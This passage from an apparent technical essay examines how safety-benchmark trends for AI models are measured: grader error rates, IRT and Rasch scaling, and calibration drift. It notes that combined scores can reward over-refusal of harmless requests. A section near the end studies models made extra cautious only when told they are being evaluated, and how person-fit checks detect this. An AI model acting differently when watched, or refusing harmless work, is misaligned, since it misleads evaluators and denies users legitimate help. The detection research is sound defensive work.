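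Reducing the standard error of the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percentage points would take about 10,000 human-labelled safe responses. Sensitivity is also hard to estimate, because unsafe responses are rare. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten unsafe ones.

The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor. Its denominator, sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, is called Youden's J. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that guesses has a J of 0. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of 1.3 for the grader above and by about 11 if J is 0.09.

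Comparing two models is easier if the grader has the same error rates on both. The false alarms then largely cancel, and the reported difference equals the true difference times J, the grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The comparison ranks the models correctly but understates the gap between them. If the error rates differ, the comparison can rank the models in the wrong order, and correcting both with one shared calibration set can make the error worse.

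*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a case in MMLU-Pro's biology questions. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
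| Formula, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from the average human label in the calibration set and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's averages on the test and calibration sets. When the grader is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. This avoids dividing by J, but here the estimate was still three times too large. Fiedler advises evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) and J with confidence intervals, and to compare J between models before sharing a calibration set. These results come from exam questions, but the arithmetic is the same for refusals.

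### How accurate safety graders are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. One set had 400 responses from four models, including refusals. The other had 330 non-refusal responses from GPT-4o mini, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Four of the six graders used the same underlying language model as JADES, so most of the comparison is between grading methods rather than between the models behind them.

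JADES did best on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2% and false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set because its designers made that set, but it also led on the second, which another grader's designers made.

When unsafe responses are rare, a grader can be highly accurate overall and still raise many false alarms. A grader from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, was right about 85.5% of the responses in the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. Even JADES's false-alarm rate of 3.9% is several times the failure rate that companies now report on saturated tests. Those tests include many plain refusals, on which graders presumably make fewer false alarms, so the 3.9% rate can't be assumed to apply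 to them.

A grader's results depend heavily on which responses it grades. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) and *A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested the HarmBench classifier.

| Test | Responses | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mu, first set | 400, including refusals | 88.3% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100, half of them harmful | 83% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Gemma 27B | Plain requests, balanced sample of flagged responses | 58% |
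| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B | Plain requests, balanced sample of flagged responses | 45% |

The last two accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing. They come from an audit with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open-weight models. To save labelling effort, the researchers had people label only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, and people judged 22% of these to be harmful. This filtering had therefore removed most of the easy refusals before the other graders were tested.

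The audit shows that graders are least reliable on responses that another grader labels harmful, though it doesn't show that they get half of ordinary responses wrong. On a nearly saturated test, responses labeled harmful make up most of the reported failures. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Style, artifacts and reruns

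A new model may write differently from its predecessor without being any more or less harmful. Eiras and colleagues simulated this by having a language model rewrite 100 responses in other styles. Human labels for the story versions all matched the original labels, but the labels from four classifiers changed.

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
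|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 responses, so the smaller changes could be chance, but the change for HarmBench is large enough to matter. If the true unsafe rate is 10%, the error formula with HarmBench's error rates gives a reported rate of 29% for the original style and 19% for stories, so a model that moved towards storytelling would seem to have become much safer.

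Length can have a similar effect. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to each response, WildGuard missed every harmful response. HarmBench's miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as they lengthened the passage. They designed this as an attack on the grader, but graders could also miss harmful responses from a model that ordinarily surrounds harmful details with a lot of harmless text.

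Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer. When the only difference was an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the response with the apology, while Command R tended to prefer the one without it. In a more realistic test, with responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the order of the responses had an effect of up to 29 points. A panel of three graders with opposing biases was less sensitive to both changes, but still affected by them.

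These graders agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of the pairs. Rerunning the same comparisons with randomness switched off changed up to 5.7% of the verdicts, although each model's win rate moved by less than one point. The graders date from 2024 and compared pairs, so the exact figures may not apply to current graders that label single responses. But a half-point shift is as large as many differences between successive models on saturated tests.

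### Graders that reverse a ranking

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three older open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and graded the results in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% with string matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for the classifier contained no refusal phrase but were no use to the attacker, because they only translated the request back into English.

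Another attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to refine the request over several rounds. The choice of grader changed which target model looked safest against PAIR.

| Grader | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 has the highest failure rate according to the classifier and the lowest according to the other two graders. With only 50 requests, some of the gaps could be due to chance. The graders may also have judged different responses, because a separate scoring model chose which of several candidate responses went to the classifier. The reversal therefore reflects the whole grading procedure, not just the final verdict.

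Changing the grader doesn't always change the conclusion. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a test of a safety guardrail in which researchers regraded all the stored responses with GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 mini counted fewer attacks as successful, so the success rates fell, but the attack condition that had done better under GPT-5 nano still did better in all ten model-attack pairs with room to change. Three other graders also showed a difference in the same direction, but their success rates varied because some counted working code without its harmful part as a success and others didn't.

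The error formula helps explain the contrast. If each grader errs at the same rates in both conditions, switching graders changes the size of the difference between the conditions but not its direction. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the graders used very different definitions of success, and their errors probably depended on each model's writing style.

### The many-facet Rasch model

School examiners have a similar problem when some of them mark essays more harshly than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, adds a term for the grader to the Rasch model:

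logit P = θ − b − c.

P is now the probability that a grader labels the response safe, and c is the grader's severity. Raising c by one unit lowers the log-odds of a safe label by one for every model and prompt.

To estimate c, the evaluator needs several graders to label the same responses, which is called a crossed design. If the old grader labels only the old model's responses and the new grader only the new model's, the evaluator can't separate θ from c, because adding 0.5 to both the new model's θ and the new grader's c would leave every probability unchanged.

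In this invented example, all the prompts are equally difficult and the company has published only the 90% and the 96%.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 93% |
| New model | 94%, if the severity model holds | 96% |

The published gain is 0.98 logits. The new grader labels 93% of the old model's stored responses safe, so 0.39 logits of the gain come from a more lenient grader and 0.59 from the model. If this split is right, the old grader should label about 94% of the new model's responses safe. If it labelled only 90% safe, the new grader would be especially lenient towards the new model, and a single severity term would not describe it.

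The labels in a crossed design aren't independent, because all the graders see the same response, which may be unusually good or bad for that model. An analyst can allow for this by giving each response its own θ, which then measures that response's safety, and averaging the θ values for each model.

### Severity in language-model graders

No published work seems to apply the many-facet model to the graders of refusal benchmarks, but researchers have applied it to language models that grade other texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes a version for five-point ratings of summaries, fitted separately to human and language-model raters.

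The closest match to a change of grader is a study of essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which 12 language models marked 2,377 school essays at least three times each. On the Brazilian essays, marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient graders differed by an average of 219 points. Yet every grader's marks correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation ignores a constant difference in severity, so it can't show whether two graders would give the same pass rate.

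Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. Severity changed in all five, by up to 133 points. In the pair with the largest change, mixing marks from the two versions would have made the pupils seem to get that much worse. Calibrating each version on essays with human marks reduced this false decline to about 0.1 points, although the graders still disagreed about individual essays. Marking each essay repeatedly made a grader's average more stable but no closer to the human mark.

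Re-marking the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes in severity, and detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. With pass/fail labels on a saturated refusal test, it would take far more responses. For example, a new grader with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would flag none of 20 safe responses about 74% of the time.

A provider can also withdraw access to an old grader, as happened with one of the 12 graders partway through Sunkavalli's study. A company that has stored its old responses can still regrade them with the new grader, but it can no longer have the old grader label the new model's responses.

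### What a severity term cannot correct

A severity term assumes that a grader is equally harsh or lenient towards everything it grades. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested this on nine language models that answered ten questions about each of a set of social media comments. It placed the models on a scale already fitted to thousands of human annotators. All nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. Among 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52. If the same holds for refusal graders, switching to a more capable grader could by itself lower the reported unsafe rate.

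Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Severity also depended on whom a comment attacked, and 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group showed a significant difference. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected.

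A grader that favours one model family's style can distort a safety trend. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. Suppose a new grader is 0.4 logits more lenient towards one company's models and no different towards the rest. The many-facet model would estimate a small average change in severity and count most of the 0.4 as extra strictness in that company's models. An analyst can add a term for each pairing of grader and model family, but these terms show only how graders differ from one another. If all the graders favour the same style, the analyst can detect this only with human labels for each family's responses.

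Severity also describes only one kind of grader error. In the earlier example, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 1.5% looks like a change in severity of about 0.6 logits when the true unsafe rate is 1%. On a hard test where the true rate is 50%, the same change raises the reported unsafe rate only from 40% to 41%, and a 0.6-logit correction would lower it to 28%. A severity term suits graders that set different thresholds for calling a response unsafe, while the error formula suits graders that mislabel a fixed share of responses. An evaluator can tell which applies by regrading responses from both strict and lax models.

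### Wrong labels in the test itself

Tests graded against an answer key have some errors in the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for such errors in 20,986 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Many of the items ask which of two or more responses is better, and some of those concern safety.

Land and Bikel used a four-parameter IRT model, which adds a ceiling to the three-parameter model because even the most able test-taker may not always match the key. They fitted two curves to each item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0. They flagged the item as probably mislabelled if the second curve fitted better, because that meant more able models were less likely to give the official answer.

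In the five safety subsets, they flagged 164 of the 3,158 items they could fit, or about 5%, with a range from 4% to 7%. Across all the benchmarks, 81% of the flagged items turned out to be wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 made most of these checks after reading other models' arguments for each answer, so the 81% and 3% figures depend partly on its judgement.

A model can also score higher by learning a test's wrong labels. One reward model, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the preference-test labels that the audit had flagged, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have trained on the benchmark data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a rise in score from 95% to 99% may mean that a model has learned the mistakes.

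The audit works worst on saturated items. Land and Bikel had to leave out 359 of the 1,050 items in the easiest safety subset of RM-Bench, mostly because all the generative models gave the same answer. They also removed items on which the models' votes were tied. One of these asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", and both responses refused to help. The IRT fit can't flag such items, so somebody has to read them.

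## Whether one safety scale exists and can be estimated

A trend on a linked scale gives each model release a single score. This makes sense only if the prompts all measure the same trait, and it is useful only if evaluators can estimate the positions of prompts and models well. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published the largest study of whether these two conditions hold.

They sent 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to up to 192 chat models, with randomness switched off, and recorded one response to each. Each benchmark's own grader labelled the responses. They then dropped unanswered prompts and those on which every model had the same result, which left 5,067.

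| Benchmark | What it tests | Grader | Prompts kept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered styles | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
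| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | BLEURT-20, a trained model that scores similarity between texts | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | String match | 200 | Contextual harm |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues computed the factors in the last column from the 134 models with a valid label on every prompt. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark separately, which gave each of the 134 models eight values of θ. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could account for the correlations among the eight values. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

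A single factor fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, similar to the 0.30 that Federiakin found for one general ability on the first Hugging Face Leaderboard. CFI, another fit statistic, should exceed 0.95. It was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three.

As a check, the team fitted multidimensional IRT to the individual responses. This model gives each AI system several traits and each item a separate slope for each trait:

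P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d),

where σ is the logistic function and d sets how easy the item is. They calibrated the items on four fifths of the models and predicted the responses of the rest. A second trait improved the log-likelihood of those predictions by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. A criterion that penalises extra parameters preferred two traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" as the firm result and the third factor as a description of what is left.

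### What a combined score rewards

The refusal factor is the clearest of the three. θ on HarmBench and θ on SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with θ on OR-Bench-Hard, where a higher value means the model answers more readily, are between −0.67 and −0.77. Stricter models therefore tend to refuse more harmless requests too, as Cui and colleagues found from plain refusal rates.

A later generation can therefore raise a combined score by refusing more of everything. If a new release gains 10 points on HarmBench and 10 on SORRY-Bench but loses 15 on OR-Bench-Hard, the average of the three rises by 1.7 points. It would fall only if the loss exceeded 20. Averaging all eight benchmarks makes the problem worse, because five of them test refusal of harmful requests and only OR-Bench-Hard is a plain test of over-refusal. A release that gained 10 points on each of the five could lose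 nearly 50 on OR-Bench-Hard before the average fell.

Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raises the mean correlation among the three refusal benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. With this change, 25 adaptively chosen prompts reproduce the models' ranking on the composite at 0.96 instead of 0.79. But models now score higher for refusing harmless requests. The most coherent scale in these data therefore measures strictness, and a higher score isn't necessarily better.

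These correlations still leave room for real improvement. A correlation of −0.77 leaves about 41% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard scores unexplained by strictness on the other test, and −0.67 leaves about 55%. Some of this variance is noise, and some is presumably there because some models distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than others.

### Whether the graders explain the factors

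Two of the groupings are odd. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, yet they belong to different factors. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal, but it is in the truthfulness factor with TruthfulQA, and that factor has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

The graders line up with the factors exactly. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the first factor, smaller trained models graded the two in the second, and string matching graded the two in the third. If factors and grader types were unrelated, eight benchmarks would fall into the same groups of four, two and two about one time in 210. (Sorting the graders into three types takes some judgement, so this figure is only a rough guide.)

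Scoring by string matching could produce a factor that reflects only phrasing. A model that declines in unusual words would fail both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, while one that begins every reply with an apology would pass both.

Differences between graders probably don't explain the whole pattern. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65 even though their graders differ, which suggests that both reflect a shared tendency. AdvBench's requests are also blunt, so mostly very lax models fail them. The benchmark can separate those models from the rest but may rank the others differently from HarmBench. For Do-Not-Answer, content may matter, since some of its prompts concern misinformation and the safe response is to correct a false claim.

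Regrading all the stored responses with one grader and repeating the factor analysis would do much to settle whether the third factor is real. If AdvBench then loaded on the same factor as HarmBench, the third factor was mostly an artefact of string matching. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data, so others could run this test.

They call the names summaries of the pattern of results and "not necessarily validated constructs", and their own post about the study says they "eyeballed" them. A study of questionnaires shows why this caution is sensible. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models and found one component that explained 47.1% of the variance. Naming this component after a human trait could mislead, because it partly reflected how readily a model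 agrees with statements about having feelings or a body.

Factor analysis also assumes that the factors relate to the tests in the same way for every test-taker. Federiakin doubts this for language models, because the term "language model" covers such different systems, and suggests looking for subgroups with different factor structures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the method's assumptions do not hold for language models at all.

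For measuring trends, the most important subgroups to compare are model generations. Developers are trying to make models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on both kinds of request in Anthropic's harder set. If the two kinds of refusal become less correlated in newer models, OR-Bench-Hard will stop working as a reversed measure of strictness. A scale that fitted the models of 2025 could then fail to fit those of 2027, even if no prompt or grader had changed. Fitting older and newer models separately would reveal this, but with only 134 models, each group would be small.

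### Safety and general reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, applies multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Ten of the benchmarks test safety and six test general reasoning. Without using these labels, the method found two main dimensions that matched this division, and both appeared again when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

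The table gives the correlation of some benchmark scores with each dimension. The direction of a dimension is arbitrary, and Ai2's safety dimension runs from safe to unsafe, so the last column reverses the published signs.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen (hateful language) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
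| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |

BBQ is meant to test bias, but many of its questions require the model to keep track of who did what, so a more capable model scores higher without being any less biased. On WMDP, more capable models look less safe because they answer more of the questions about dangerous knowledge correctly. A safety score that averaged the two would partly measure capability, which rises with nearly every generation.

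A single benchmark can also mix prompts that measure different things. WildJailbreak has 2,250 prompts, of which 250 are harmless requests that test for over-refusal. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts are associated with the safety dimension and the harmless ones with general reasoning. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were also much less associated with safety than its other prompts.

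This seems to conflict with the finding that OR-Bench-Hard measures strictness in reverse. The choice of benchmarks may explain much of the difference. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning tests, so they could not have found over-refusal grouped with reasoning. OR-Bench-Hard is also closely tied to strictness because its prompts were selected from those that models had already refused. Over-refusal may well come from both general caution and failure to understand a harmless request, in proportions that depend on the prompts. Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and all the models it analyzed date from March 2025 or earlier.

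Researchers test whether θ on one capability benchmark predicts results on another. Spagliardi and colleagues did not run this test for safety benchmarks because they cover different harms rather than one competence.

### Traits that a model can have too much of

For a tendency such as caution, both too little and too much can make a model fail, which the two-parameter model can't represent. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, proposed a model for such tendencies, which they call propensities. Each item has an ideal band with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a model is likely to pass if its θ lies inside:

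P(pass) = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

The first σ falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the second when it is too high. The term a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, makes the sides steeper for narrow bands. The term A = 1/σ(a′r)² sets the probability at the middle of the band to 1, so the probability at either limit is roughly 50%.

An ambiguous chemistry question calls for a general answer. Suppose its ideal band runs from −1 to 1 and a = 1.

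| Strictness (θ) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct response | 7% | 57% | 100% | 57% | 7% |

If a developer's releases moved steadily from −2 to 2, this score would rise and then fall. A score of 57% on one such item could mean that a model is too lax or too strict, but items with other bands can distinguish the two cases. For a plainly harmful request, no amount of strictness is too much, so b_u is infinite and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. For a plainly harmless request, b_l is minus infinity and the curve only falls as strictness increases. HarmBench and OR-Bench prompts could then share one strictness scale without anyone reversing the scores.

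The limits of each band come from a language model, which reads the item and a written rubric and rates it on a scale from −3 to 3. This is useful for tracking trends because the ratings don't depend on which other AI models took the test, so adding a stricter generation would not move the zero. However, changing the rater could shift the scale, as changing the grader can. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, used GPT-5.1 to rate 8,376 new items, whereas the earlier study had used GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1's ratings matched both limits intended by the items' generator for 30.5% of the items, and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

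Evidence that the approach works comes from four other tendencies: preferring red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push 12 models to seven levels of each. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimated θ correlated with the intended level at 0.9 or higher, though for one model's introversion the correlation was only 0.12. Adding tendencies to capabilities as predictors improved predictions on six unfamiliar benchmarks only slightly, by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Refusal strictness is not among these four tendencies or the 28 in the later battery, so someone would have to write and test a rubric for it.

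### Few test-takers, many of them related

Even where a single scale is reasonable, evaluators have to estimate it from a small number of models. If a prompt divides the models perfectly, with every strict one passing and every lax one failing, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. In small samples, such splits often happen by chance. An evaluator who picks the prompts with the highest discrimination will therefore pick many that divided the models only by chance.

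Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their models into two random halves and fitting the two-parameter model to each. They took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other half.

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

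The priors pull extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. This helps a great deal, but the best AdvBench prompts still lose about a third of their apparent discrimination. Fisher information depends on the square of a, so if an item's true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, the item provides only 46% of the expected information at its difficulty, and the standard error is about 1.5 times as large as the evaluator thinks. At 28%, the standard error would be about 3.6 times as large. The full sample is twice the size of each half, so its estimates should hold up somewhat better.

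Estimation can fail with smaller samples of models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model. An attempt to fit it to 15 models did not converge and produced values of θ from −15.9 to 11.1, while the one-parameter version worked. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulties estimated from 12 models changed little when any one model was removed, but this doesn't show whether a different 12 would give similar estimates.

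*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods in simulations based on six benchmarks, across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models, or when the models' abilities were skewed or clustered.

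Language models cluster because many are closely related. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and five developers account for 100. The list includes GPT-4o mini under two names, and two other entries appear to duplicate each other. It also includes Llama Guard 4, which is a safety classifier, not an ordinary chat model. Few of the most advanced commercial models are represented. Only three Claude models had results on all eight benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 generation appears only in its mini and nano versions.

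Twenty siblings that learned from similar data are not 20 independent test-takers. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for this:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 134 models came in families of five with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 45 independent ones. The standard error of a medium-difficulty Rasch item would be about 0.30 logits instead of 0.17. Relatives can also create factors of their own, if a family's shared habits make two benchmarks correlate.

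One remedy is to leave out near-duplicate models. For their audit of wrong labels, Land and Bikel chose 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) also kept only one setting per model, because duplicates would make scores look more predictable than they are. Leaving out near-duplicates makes the sample even smaller, but it may still be worthwhile for refusals, because 40 varied models could provide more information about a prompt than 100 that mostly share three or four ancestors.

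### Selected prompts and random prompts

If the item parameters are good, a short test of well-chosen prompts should predict full scores better than a random test of the same length. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-prompt test for each factor and used it to predict full scores for held-out models.

| Factor | Error, selected prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
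|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selection clearly helps with the first two but hardly at all with the third. In adaptive tests of single benchmarks, the advantage shrank quickly as the number of prompts grew. With ten prompts, adaptive tests had 18% to 34% less error than random prompts on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25, the advantage was 4% to 21%, and with 50, random prompts did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For the composite of all eight, about 55 random prompts were needed to match 25 adaptive ones.

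Choosing what to average mattered more than choosing prompts. With 25 random prompts, reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the rank correlation with the full composite from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any prompt selection method achieved without the reversal.

Short tests are most useful for checking a model dozens of times during training. Ai2 also warns that if the most informative prompts are publicly identified, someone could remove them to produce a test that an unsafe model passes.

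### Models unlike those in the calibration

All of these checks used random splits, so the held-back models resembled the ones used for calibration, but a new release may not. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested the effect of this difference on 19 capability benchmarks with at least 84 models each. They compared 11 ways of predicting a model's full score from a few prompts, first on models similar to the calibration set and then on stronger ones. For the stronger models, they calibrated on the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

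The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods. P-IRT predicts the missing responses with an IRT model, and GP-IRT combines that prediction with a weighted average. AIPW adjusts the plain average using predictions, much as PPI++ does for graders.

| Method | Similar models, 50 prompts | Stronger models, 50 prompts | Similar models, 200 prompts | Stronger models, 200 prompts |
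|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random prompts | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random prompts | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The regression fails on stronger models. The IRT methods are far more accurate than the regression there, but they lose their advantage over the plain average and do worse than it, by a margin that grows with more prompts. More prompts reduce the chance error in any method, but they can't remove the bias from item parameters that don't suit the new models. Zhang and colleagues also found that errors grew as a model's pattern of successes and failures became less like those in the calibration set.

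This is a serious warning against freezing a calibration and scoring future releases on it. The warning matters less when the releases answered different prompts, because a plain average then has a worse problem. The plain average is safest when every release can answer the same random sample of prompts.

Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Zipbench* (2026) describes short tests built from a band of models covering three quarters of the range and applied to models outside it. When the tests were built from weaker models and applied to stronger ones, the new method's error was 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for tinyBenchmarks, the source of P-IRT and GP-IRT. This is an easier task than jumping from the bottom half to the top 30%, and the published comparison leaves out the plain average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the benchmark scores of 27 new models, using only data from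 before each model's release plus five of its own scores. Their median error was 4.83 points, barely worse than the 4.6 points for scores hidden at random. But that error is larger than most changes between successive releases in OpenAI's tables, so the predictions would be too coarse for a safety trend.

Another approach is to include items whose difficulty exceeds the ability of current models. *GIM* (2026), a capability benchmark, has many items harder than the strongest tested model's θ of about 1.63, so stronger models will not hit the ceiling soon. However, the difficulties of the hardest items were estimated from models that mostly failed them. *GIM* fixes its item parameters so that future models can be scored without refitting. It also scores each model separately on 615 public and 205 private items, and any model whose two results differ by more than two standard errors is to be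 reviewed.

Newer models don't always refuse more, so a new release may well fall inside the old range of θ. It can still differ from the calibration models in which prompts it refuses, especially if its developer has changed how it handles ambiguous requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise recalibrating for future models. Nobody seems to have tested how much recalibration matters for refusals, but their data could be used to do so by calibrating on models released before some date and checking how well the fit predicts which prompts later models refuse.

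### Models that are cautious only in tests

A fitted IRT model can also flag responses that don't fit the scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models through the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every HarmBench prompt or only on some. They computed a person-fit statistic, which is low when a model fails easy items and passes hard ones. Their cut-off wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

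| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit | Typical change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category of harm | 90% | +0.24 to +0.35 logits |
| Prompts with a trigger phrase | 97% | +0.24 to +0.35 logits |
| Every prompt | 35% | +1.69 logits |

The method works worst where the distortion is largest. Extra caution on every prompt looks like real strictness, as with anchors that all drift together, and a shift of 1.69 logits raises a 50% chance of a safe response to 84%. Comparing θ with the same model's earlier value caught 84% of these cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind. But a new release has no earlier value, and its predecessor's θ can't replace it because the evaluator is trying to measure the difference between the two.

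## What equated reports of safety trends would say

Developers often rerun the previous model alongside the new one, so the older model has two scores on a test of the same name, one in its own system card and one in its successor's. The difference between these scores shows how much has changed besides the model, which is enough information to rework several published claims.

### Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1

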